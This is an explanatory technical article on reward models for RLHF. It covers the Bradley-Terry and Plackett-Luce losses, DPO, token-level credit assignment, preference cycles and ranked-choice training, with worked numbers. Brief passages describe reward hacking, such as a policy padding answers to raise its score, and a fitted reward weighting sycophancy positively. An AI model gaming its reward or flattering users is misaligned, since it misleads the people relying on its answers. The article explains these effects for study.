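# Reward models beyond pairwise comparison: rankings, step scores and token rewards

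## What a pairwise reward model learns

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a number for the answer's quality. Developers need that number because reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a score, and nobody can write a formula for "helpful" or "well put". But people can say which of two answers they prefer. Training a language model on these judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The method began outside language; in 2017, Christiano and colleagues used it to train agents on Atari games from people's choices between clips of gameplay (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). OpenAI's InstructGPT and then ChatGPT made it a standard part of building a chat assistant. As of 2026, it is one of several training stages, along with training on problems whose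 answers a program can check.

### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible answer y, and it produces an answer by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first fine-tune it on written demonstrations so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. They then keep a frozen copy, called the reference model, to measure how far the policy moves during later training.

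The next step is to collect comparisons. The policy produces several answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Their example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was correct as of its last update, and suggests checking a current source. The user's preference for the longer reply is one data point.

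A reward model fitted to many such choices can score answers that no person has seen. During reinforcement learning, the policy answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes high-scoring answers more likely while limiting the size of each update. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe training InstructGPT this way, with about 40 contractors, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

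The policy does not maximise the score alone. The usual objective is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. In practice each sampled answer earns its score minus β times that logarithm. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become twenty times as probable as it was under the reference model loses 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, from its score.

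The penalty exists because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what labelers compared. On very different text, the policy can raise its measured reward without improving the quality of its answers, which is called reward hacking. For instance, if labelers mildly favour long answers, the policy can score higher by padding its answers.

A reward model is also useful without further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores, including those that are high because of the reward model's mistakes.

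### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Fitting the reward model takes a rule that connects scores to choices. Almost everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Its classic use, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains, is rating players: each has a fixed ability, the result of any one game is partly chance, and many results together reveal the abilities. For answers, let exp(r) stand for an answer's strength, and suppose that its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined:

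P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) )

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))) ) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

where σ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The gap in reward is therefore the log odds of the preference. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

To fit the scores, one looks for the reward model under which the recorded choices are most probable. Multiplying the probabilities of all the choices, taking the logarithm and flipping the sign turns this into a loss to minimise. For one pair with winner w and loser l it is

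loss = −log σ( r(w) − r(l) )

Suppose the reward model wrongly scores the winner at 0.2 and the loser at 1.0. The gap is −0.8, the predicted chance of the actual choice is 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. The slope of the loss is −0.69 for the winner's score and +0.69 for the loser's, where 0.69 is 1 − 0.31, the predicted chance of the opposite choice. A gradient step of size 0.5, applied directly to the scores, raises the winner by 0.345 to 0.545 and lowers the loser to 0.655. The predicted chance is now 0.47 and the loss is 0.75. One more step puts the winner ahead. If the gap had started at +3, the slopes would have been only ±0.05, so pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently barely change it.

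A real reward model computes every answer's score with the same weights, so training cannot adjust each score independently. Developers replace a language model's output layer with a small one that computes a single number from the model's internal summary of the text, which is a list of 4,096 values in LLaMA 7B. Liu and colleagues point out that if only this last layer is trained, the problem is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' lists. Each update therefore also raises the score of every other answer that resembles the preferred one in the ways that distinguish it from the rejected one. In the PRISM pair, the preferred reply was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a single comparison cannot show which of these properties made it preferred. Separating the effect of correctness from that of length requires other pairs in which the correct reply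 is not also the longer one.

The labels are also noisy. In the InstructGPT work, labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose data they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labelers about 70% of the time. These accuracies are close to the rate at which labelers agree with one another, which leaves little room for a better fit to the same kind of label.

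### Only differences count

The loss depends on the scores only through the difference r(w) − r(l). Adding 50 to both scores in the worked example makes them 50.2 and 51.0, but the predicted chance is still 0.31. The added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x) for any function f of the prompt, r′ and r fit the data equally well.

This does not harm training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove that two rewards that differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy under the KL-penalised objective. The best policy is the same because f(x) adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift their scores, for convenience, so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

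Training on pairs of answers to the same prompt does not make scores comparable across prompts. If an answer to one prompt scores 2.1 and an answer to another scores 1.4, the first is not necessarily better, because no labeler compared answers across the two prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives a more general condition, that scores are comparable only between answers, or features of answers, connected by a chain of similar training comparisons. If a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, it does not establish how a good poem should score relative to a good program, although the model will still score both.

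The same freedom makes it possible to drop the separate reward model. For any fixed reward, the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is out of reach. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

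r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The awkward second term depends only on the prompt, so it vanishes when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. What remains is a log-ratio reward: β times the log of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry loss gives direct preference optimization, or DPO:

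loss = −log σ( β log( π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x) ) − β log( π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x) ) )

DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without sampling during training or a separate reward model. If training has tripled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, then with β = 0.1 the difference in implied reward is 0.1 × (ln 3 + ln 2), or about 0.18. This corresponds to a 54% chance that the preferred answer would be chosen. The loss is still high, so further updates keep widening the gap.

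In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising posts and at single-turn dialogue. Those tests did not settle which method is better for larger models. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning still performs better in practice, although it takes more resources, but he concedes that the advantage is hard to quantify. DPO changes how the policy is trained but keeps the same assumptions about preferences. It still learns from pairs of whole answers through the Bradley-Terry model, though the log-ratio also splits into a sum over tokens, which later methods use.

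### From whole answers to single tokens

The standard design has three restrictions. Labels compare two answers at a time. The reward model returns one score for the whole answer, regardless of length. In reinforcement learning, the reward arrives only after the last token.

Researchers have found ways to lift each of these limits. The Plackett-Luce model handles labels that order several answers by treating a ranking as repeated choice of the best remaining item. Nagpal (2025) notes in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* that the Bradley-Terry model is its two-item case. Scoring parts of an answer can be separate from rewarding them during training. For example, a model that scores every step of a proof may be used only to pick the best of several finished proofs.

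*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes writing as a series of decisions, using the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward comes once, at the end. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which actions earned or lost that reward.

Two quantities make the problem precise. The value of a partial answer is the final reward one can expect from it if the policy carries on from there. In symbols, the definition in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) is V(s) = E[R | s], where s is the state and R the final reward. The advantage of a token is the change in value that it brings about, plus any reward paid at that moment:

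A = reward now + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose a policy is given the prompt "What is 17 + 26 − 3?", with a reward of 1 for ending on 40 and 0 otherwise. It gets such sums right 60% of the time, but this time it writes five tokens: 33, −, 3, =, 30. The values might be as follows, with the final reward of 0 used as the value after the last token.

| Token | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
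| 33 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| − | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| = | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.04 |

Nearly all of the drop in value came at the first token, where the policy added 17 and 26 and got 33. The subtraction that follows is correct. If the policy had written 43 instead of 33, the value might have risen to 0.90, an advantage of +0.30.

The advantages sum to −0.60, which is the final reward minus the value at the start. The intermediate values always cancel, so accurate advantages don't change the total but assign it to the tokens responsible. A method that uses only a score for the whole answer applies the same −0.60 to every token, including the harmless ones. These errors average out over many samples, since a minus sign appears in right answers as well as wrong ones, but this takes more data as answers grow longer.

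Values have to be estimated because they can't be read off the text. One way is to sample rollouts, which are continuations of a partial answer. If 5 of 100 rollouts from "33" reach 40, the value is about 0.05. PPO trains a second network to predict the value at every token. Lambert explains that some later algorithms drop this network to save memory and give every token in an answer the same advantage. Even under PPO, a pairwise reward model gives one number at the end, and any finer credit depends on how accurate the value network is.

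Reasoning tasks, where answers are right or wrong, can use two other kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from whether the final answer is correct. It needs no pairs, and in its usual form it predicts at every token the chance that the final answer will be correct. In training, all five tokens above would carry the label "wrong". A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the reasoning, and its labels would mark the addition as wrong and could mark the subtraction as right. An ORM's predictions are much like values, but an ORM learns from a fixed set of labelled answers, while a value function changes with the current policy. A PRM's labels may differ from both, because a correct step may not help reach the answer.

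### Preferences that run in a circle

One limit of scoring each answer with a single number is that the scores cannot represent majority preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third of the labelers rank three answers A, B, C; a third rank them B, C, A; and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward that followed these majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although the labelers split two to one.

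Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, ties aside, a reward can reproduce the majority's choices exactly when they contain no such cycle. They also prove that, with at least three labelers, the chance of at least one cycle among n answers approaches 1 as n grows. The second result is less damaging than it sounds, because it requires only one cycle among many answers and assumes that the labelers' rankings come from a distribution in which each answer has a fixed strength. In a large enough population, the majorities would follow those strengths, so the cycles come from polling a small panel. The three-way split above is a harder case, because polling more people would not remove it.

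The Bradley-Terry model can also fail when preferences contain no cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the model holds if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. For example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. If labelers choose A over C only 60% of the time, their preferences still rank A first, B second and C third, but the model cannot fit all three percentages.

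Collecting rankings does not remove the cycle. The labelers in the example had already given complete rankings, and the Plackett-Luce model also attaches one number to each answer. Denser rewards don't help by themselves either, because step or token scores add up to a total, and totals always fall into a single order. To represent a cycle, a model must evaluate both answers together. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) trains a model to predict the winner of a pair directly. The general preference model of *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each answer a list of numbers instead of one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes how this model then computes a score for the pair, which changes sign when the two answers swap places. With enough numbers in the list, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

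## InstructGPT's rankings and the Plackett-Luce reward model

OpenAI's labelers were judging more than two answers at a time before InstructGPT. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. They showed labelers four answers to each prompt and asked for the best one. They did this to save reading time, since a labeler has to read the prompt only once, however many answers come with it. In early experiments they had asked for absolute scores, but people found it hard to score consistently.

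To fit a reward model to these choices, they gave each answer a chance of winning equal to its share of the total strength:

loss = −log [ exp(r(b)) / ( exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + exp(r(3)) + exp(r(4)) ) ]

where b is the answer the labeler picked. With two answers instead of four, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. Five thousand such choices were enough for the style task, where people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation took 60,000 labels and produced a policy that mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, which would have taught the reward model to favour it. The labels were also noisy. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%, and with the hired labelers on only 38% to 46%.

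Picking the best of four answers shows that it beat the other three, but not how those three compare with each other. A full ranking adds that information. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) measured the benefit in a driving simulator and a spacecraft-landing game, with 25 queries per run. Learning from rankings of three options worked as well as learning from choices of the best of five.

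### Splitting rankings into pairs

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,000 prompts in their reward-model data therefore yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

Their first approach was to shuffle all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each of nine ranked answers appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled data used the same text for eight separate updates. Reward models of this kind tend to overfit as soon as they see data a second time. The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and use them in a single update:

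loss = −[ 2 / (K(K − 1)) ] · Σ log σ( r(w) − r(l) )

where the sum runs over every pair of a higher-ranked answer w and a lower-ranked answer l. This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. It was also cheaper, because the reward model processes each answer once, and nine scores give all 36 differences. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

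Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because the smaller reward model saved computation and training one at the larger size could be unstable.

InstructGPT's labels were rankings, but it used the Bradley-Terry loss, which treats the 36 pairs as separate judgments even though many of them follow from others. For example, if a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking of A above C follows.

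### Ranking as repeated choice

The Plackett-Luce model gives a probability to the ranking as a whole. Suppose that a labeler picks the best of all K answers, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. Suppose also that every pick follows the rule that Ziegler and colleagues used, so that an answer's chance is its share of the strength still on the table. Multiplying the chances of the successive picks gives

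P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K) = ∏ₖ exp(r(yₖ)) / ( exp(r(yₖ)) + exp(r(yₖ₊₁)) + … + exp(r(y_K)) )

where y₁ is the top answer and k runs from 1 to K − 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of this product. Keeping only the first factor gives the loss for picking the best of several.

If three answers A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, their strengths are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The chance that A comes first is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. With A set aside, the chance that B beats C is 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.731. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

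Splitting the ranking into pairs gives a different number, 0.471. This is the product of the probabilities that A beats B (0.731), A beats C (0.881) and B beats C (0.731). The table compares the two calculations for all six possible rankings.

| Ranking | Plackett-Luce | Product of three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.023 |
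| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.873 |

The products in the last column do not add up to 1, so they do not define a distribution over rankings. The missing 0.127 is the probability that the three independent comparisons form a cycle, which is impossible in a ranking. In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse.

The split loss gives each pair, taken alone, the correct probability. For example, the three rankings that put A above B have Plackett-Luce probabilities of 0.486, 0.179 and 0.066, which add up to 0.731, the Bradley-Terry value. The only error in the split loss is that it treats the pairs as independent.

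The two losses also change the scores slightly differently. When a labeler returns the ranking A, B, C, a gradient step on the full-ranking loss raises A in proportion to 0.335, raises B in proportion to 0.024 and lowers C in proportion to 0.359. A step on the split loss, summed over the three pairs, raises A and lowers C in proportion to 0.388 and leaves B unchanged, because B's win over C cancels its defeat by A. Under the full-ranking loss, B shares the defeat by A with C, so that defeat counts for a little less than B's win over C.

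The pairwise and full-ranking losses need the same K scores from the reward model, so using the full-ranking loss adds almost no computation. It assumes that the odds between two answers don't depend on which other answers are available, an assumption that real choices can violate.

### How much the full ranking adds

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) worked out how much accuracy is lost by splitting rankings into pairs. They assume that labelers' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly and that the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). Here φ is a fixed list of d numbers describing the prompt and answer, and θ is the list of weights to learn. In a language model, φ would be the input to the last layer.

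Under these assumptions, both methods converge to the true weights as the number of rankings grows. With many rankings, each method's estimates follow a bell curve around the true weights, and the curve is narrower for the full-ranking method. This is because the full-ranking method uses maximum likelihood, which fits the probability of the data as a whole and makes the best use of large samples when the model is right. The split method instead maximises a product that is not the probability of the data.

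Suppose the K answers are equally good and each has its own reward to estimate. A choice among m answers carries 1 − 1/m units of information about the rewards, so a single comparison carries one half. A ranking of four, which splits into six pairs, carries 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 1.92 units, as much as about 3.8 separate comparisons. A ranking of nine, which splits into 36 pairs, carries as much as about 12. In this case, the split method needs about 6% more rankings than the full-ranking method to reach the same precision with four answers, and about 14% more with nine.

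Zhu and colleagues checked the prediction in a simulation. They drew random three-dimensional features and weights, generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine answers, and fitted both estimators. Both errors shrank with more data. The full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, by a wider margin with nine answers than with four. This was a favourable test, because the simulation satisfies the assumptions by construction. InstructGPT's rankings came from people, and its reward model had no fixed features because training changed all the model's weights.

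Their guarantee for finite samples points the other way. Apart from a regularisation term, the bound on the full-ranking estimator's error grows like

K² · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

where n is the number of rankings and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The factor K² is 16 for four answers and 81 for nine, while the bound for the split estimator has no such factor. Zhu and colleagues put this down to a loose analysis of the full-ranking case, and their simulation supports them, since a bound only limits the error from above. They also considered only small K, because people struggle to compare many items at once; they cite a recommendation of no more than seven. Still, their bound left the theory in an odd position. A longer ranking contains more information than a shorter one, but the guarantee for learning from it was worse.

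Precise weights also do not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which always choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the dataset contains. The fitted model can badly overestimate the reward of an answer that labelers rarely saw, and a policy that maximises the estimate will then choose that answer. They propose pessimism, which ranks answers by an estimate that is lower where data are scarce. The KL penalty in InstructGPT's training has a similar effect.

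### Choosing which answers to rank

Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a bound that improves with the number of answers. They kept the linear reward and the Plackett-Luce model, but instead of analysing an existing dataset as Zhu and colleagues did, they studied a setting where prompts arrive one at a time from a fixed distribution and an algorithm chooses which of the available answers to show the labeler.

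The algorithm, M-AUPO, looks for the set of answers with the highest average uncertainty. A set scores well if its answers differ in features that earlier rankings have seldom compared, and if the current reward estimate does not strongly favor one ranking of them. Finding the best set exactly is intractable in general, so M-AUPO starts with the most informative pair and adds one answer at a time. It stops when it reaches K answers or when any addition would lower the average.

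The bound applies to the suboptimality gap, the expected reward lost by using the learned policy instead of the best one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its main term after T rounds is

(d / T) · √( 1/|S₁| + 1/|S₂| + … + 1/|S_T| )

where |S_t| is the number of answers shown in round t. If every round shows K answers, this simplifies to d / √(KT). Going from two answers to eight halves the guaranteed gap.

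However, the labeler does more work in each round. The bound depends on KT, the total number of answers shown, so it guarantees the same for 100 rankings of eight answers as for 400 comparisons of two. By this measure, rankings reduce the number of prompts the labeler reads, as in Ziegler and colleagues' original argument, but not the number of answers. The true benefit may be larger, because the arithmetic above makes a ranking of eight equally good answers worth more than ten comparisons instead of four. Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of d / (K√T), which is lower than their own bound by a factor of √K.

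For the full-ranking loss, the bound's second term is proportional to K⁴/T, multiplied by a constant that grows exponentially with the permitted size of the weights. This term shrinks faster than the main term as T grows, so the bound guarantees an advantage for longer rankings only when T is large. When M-AUPO splits the rankings into pairs, the main term is the same and the second term has no K⁴ factor.

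Splitting also did better in the experiments. In a simulation with five features and 100 candidate answers per prompt, M-AUPO showed five answers per round for 200 rounds. The remaining gap was 0.04 with the full-ranking loss and 0.02 with split pairs, compared with 0.08 and 0.07 when the five answers were chosen at random. Zhu and colleagues compared the two losses on the same data, whereas in M-AUPO the loss also affects which answers the labeler sees, so the two results do not conflict. The full-ranking version has to average over possible rankings to measure uncertainty, and Lee and colleagues attribute its weaker result to errors in approximating that average.

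They then tested the split version on two real datasets, using 5,000 prompts from each. A small language model, Gemma 2B, provided the features, and an existing reward model replaced the labelers. The gap shrank as the number of answers rose from two to seven. These tests support the claim that more options help, but they don't account for the fatigue and carelessness of a person ranking seven answers.

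### Reward models trained on whole rankings

One of the two datasets, Nectar, had already been used to train a language reward model with the full-ranking loss. Nectar has about 183,000 rows, according to the listing by berkeley-nest, the group that released it. Each prompt has seven answers, which GPT-4 ranked. In November 2023, Zhu, Frick and colleagues described *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, a reward model they built from Llama2-7B-Chat and fitted to these rankings. A larger successor, *Starling-RM-34B*, used the same data and estimator with Yi-34B-Chat.

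Neither description compares the model with an otherwise identical one trained on pairs split from the rankings, so the quality of the Starling models is not evidence that the full-ranking loss works better. The developers warned that the 7B model probably shares GPT-4's preferences, including those for longer answers and certain formats. Ranking seven answers does not correct this bias. If the judge favours longer answers, that preference affects the whole ranking, and the full-ranking loss fits it more precisely.

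Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, make such preferences visible. They turned Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, into a rubric of 329 separately scored behaviours. In their experiments, a language model scores each answer on 89 of these behaviours, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. They chose the linear form of reward that Zhu and colleagues had assumed for their proofs, and a person can understand what each weight means.

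The labeling procedure follows the sequence of choices that the Plackett-Luce model describes. A language model receives the full constitution, selects the answer that best accords with it, and repeats this with the remaining answers until all are ranked. Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights by maximum likelihood to about 800 rankings for each of three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model produced its own rankings and rubric scores.

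The fitted weight on sycophancy (bending an answer towards the user's opinion) was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma had tended to rank sycophantic answers higher, although the constitution discourages them. Because the weights are explicit, the researchers could change this one directly. They selected the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt under the altered reward and fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. With a larger penalty on sycophancy, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for kinds of text absent from the training data.

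On prompts where helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm, the Gemma and Qwen rewards' rankings of answers matched those of established neural reward models about as closely as those models' rankings matched each other. The GPT-OSS reward's rankings matched less closely, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower on the other tasks.

Another of their experiments does compare the rubric reward with neural reward models trained on Bradley-Terry pairs. The researchers altered job-recommendation labels to favour gender stereotypes. GPT-OSS policies trained with the neural rewards learned the bias, while those trained with rubric rewards changed little. But each ranking in that task contained only two answers, and for two answers Plackett-Luce is the same as Bradley-Terry. The rubric-trained policies resisted the bias because the rubric has no item that scores which gender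 benefits, not because of the use of rankings. All the training in the study selected answers from fixed pools, so the study does not show how well the rubric would work when reinforcement learning searches for answers that exploit its gaps.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tests the loss directly by training a simulated robot arm on three tasks. At each iteration, GPT-5.6 Luna, an AI model that can process images, compared scenes by how far the task had progressed. In some runs, it ranked three, four or five images at a time, and the researchers fitted a Plackett-Luce reward model to the rankings. In others, it produced the same kind of rankings, but the researchers split them into pairs. In a third group, it compared only two images per query. Every method used four comparisons or rankings per iteration, and each configuration ran with five random seeds. The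 table gives the average success rate at the end of training.

| Reward model | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking, 3 images | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Full ranking, 4 images | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Full ranking, 5 images | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Split ranking, 3 images | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Split ranking, 4 images | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Split ranking, 5 images | 89% | 47% | 7% |
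| Two images per query | 89% | 39% | 38% |

The split version had the higher average in six of the nine matched comparisons. The largest difference favoured the full ranking, which scored 26% against 7% on the button-pressing task with five images. Katkuri and colleagues treat this as a sign that the full likelihood can help, but the p-value is 0.405 after correction for the nine comparisons, so chance could easily explain the difference. The ranking methods also didn't clearly beat plain pairs, even though they used more images per query.

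An experiment of this size was unlikely to detect the advantage that the theory predicts. When the items are equally good, splitting rankings of three to five items into pairs increases the data needed by only 4% to 9%, while the standard errors in these results are as high as 22 percentage points.

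## Ranked choice optimization: training directly on rankings

Developers can also train the policy directly on rankings, without a reward model, much as DPO trains it on pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) gives a general recipe for this called Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO). RCPO uses choice models from economics, which give the probability that a shopper picks each product from those on offer. The answers to a prompt take the place of the products, and DPO's log-ratio reward represents how attractive each answer is.

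### From DPO to a top-k loss

The log-ratio reward of an answer y is s(y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). The multinomial logit model is the rule Ziegler and colleagues used for picking the best of four answers, here with exp(s(y)) as the strength of y. The term β log Z(x) in DPO's reward formula cancels, as it does for pairs.

A top-k ranking puts the best k answers in order and leaves the rest unordered. Its probability is the product of k successive choices, which gives

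loss = − Σᵢ log [ exp(s(yᵢ)) / Σ exp(s(y)) ]

where i runs from 1 to k, yᵢ is the answer in place i, and the inner sum covers yᵢ and every answer not yet chosen. This is the Plackett-Luce loss stopped after k choices. With two answers and k = 1, it is the DPO loss.

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so every s is 0. A top-2 ranking of five answers then has probability 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20. A gradient step applied directly to the scores changes them in proportion to +0.80 for the best answer, +0.55 for the runner-up and −0.45 for each of the other three. DPO trained on only the best and worst answers would raise the best, lower the worst and leave the three in between unchanged.

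### A model that uses only the order

Tang and Feng also try a Mallows model, which assumes that each prompt has a central ranking and that other rankings become less likely the further they depart from it. For most measures of distance, finding the chance that a labeler picks a given answer means summing over every possible ranking. Tang and Feng use a distance called the reverse major index, for which the sum has a simple form:

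P(y is picked from S) = φᵈ / ( 1 + φ + … + φⁿ⁻¹ )

Here n is the number of answers in the set S, d is how many of them the central ranking places above y, and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when labelers' rankings are more scattered. With φ = 0.5 and three answers, the first, second and third answers in the central ranking have chances of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, however far apart they are in quality.

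During training, the policy's log-ratio rewards determine the central ranking. If the labeler picks one best answer, the loss is −log φ times the number of answers the policy scores above it. A count has no useful gradient, so Tang and Feng replace each 0 or 1 in it with a sigmoid of the difference in scores. For a top-k ranking, the loss compares each ranked answer with the next one down, with more weight near the top, and compares the last ranked answer with all the unranked ones. They estimate φ from how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, so prompts on which it is more certain get more weight.

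The smoothed Mallows loss responds less to large mistakes than the DPO loss does. If the policy scores the rejected answer 3 points above the preferred one, the slope of the DPO loss is 0.95, close to its maximum of 1. The slope of the sigmoid in the Mallows loss is only 0.045, compared with 0.25 when the two scores are equal. A wrong label therefore does less damage, but the policy also learns little from its worst errors. Smoothing also makes the loss depend again on the size of the score gaps, not just on the order of the answers.

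### Results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

For the main experiment, Tang and Feng took about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and sampled five answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked the answers. Ordinary DPO trained on the best and worst of the five, while another version trained on all seven pairs that follow from a top-2 ranking.

GPT-4.1-mini then compared the trained models' answers with fixed reference answers. The references came from GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval 2 (805 instructions) and from an older GPT-4 for Arena-Hard (500 technical problems). For the UltraFeedback test prompts, they were the dataset's own preferred answers. AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for answer length.

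| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback test | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 42.5% | – |
| DPO, best and worst | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 62.4% | 1.5 |
| DPO, all implied pairs | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% | 52.0% | 11.5 |
| Logit, top 2 | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 64.0% | 3.5 |
| Mallows, top 2 | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 68.9% | 3.5 |

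Logit top-2 beats DPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate but trails it by 1.1 points after the benchmark's correction for length. Mallows top-2 leads DPO by 12.8 points on the raw win rate but by only 0.7 on the corrected one. Much of the gain on this benchmark therefore seems to come from longer answers. The Arena-Hard and UltraFeedback test results in this experiment have no length correction.

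The results also depend on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard instead, DPO scored 25.9%, Mallows top-2 25.8% and logit top-2 24.9%. With the same judge but Gemma-2-9B as the starting model, Mallows top-2 scored 51.0% and DPO 49.4%, but the 95% intervals overlap.

DPO on all implied pairs did worst of the trained models, but this is weak evidence against splitting rankings into pairs. Tang and Feng used the seven pairs as separate training examples, an approach that had made InstructGPT's reward model overfit and may have caused overfitting here too.

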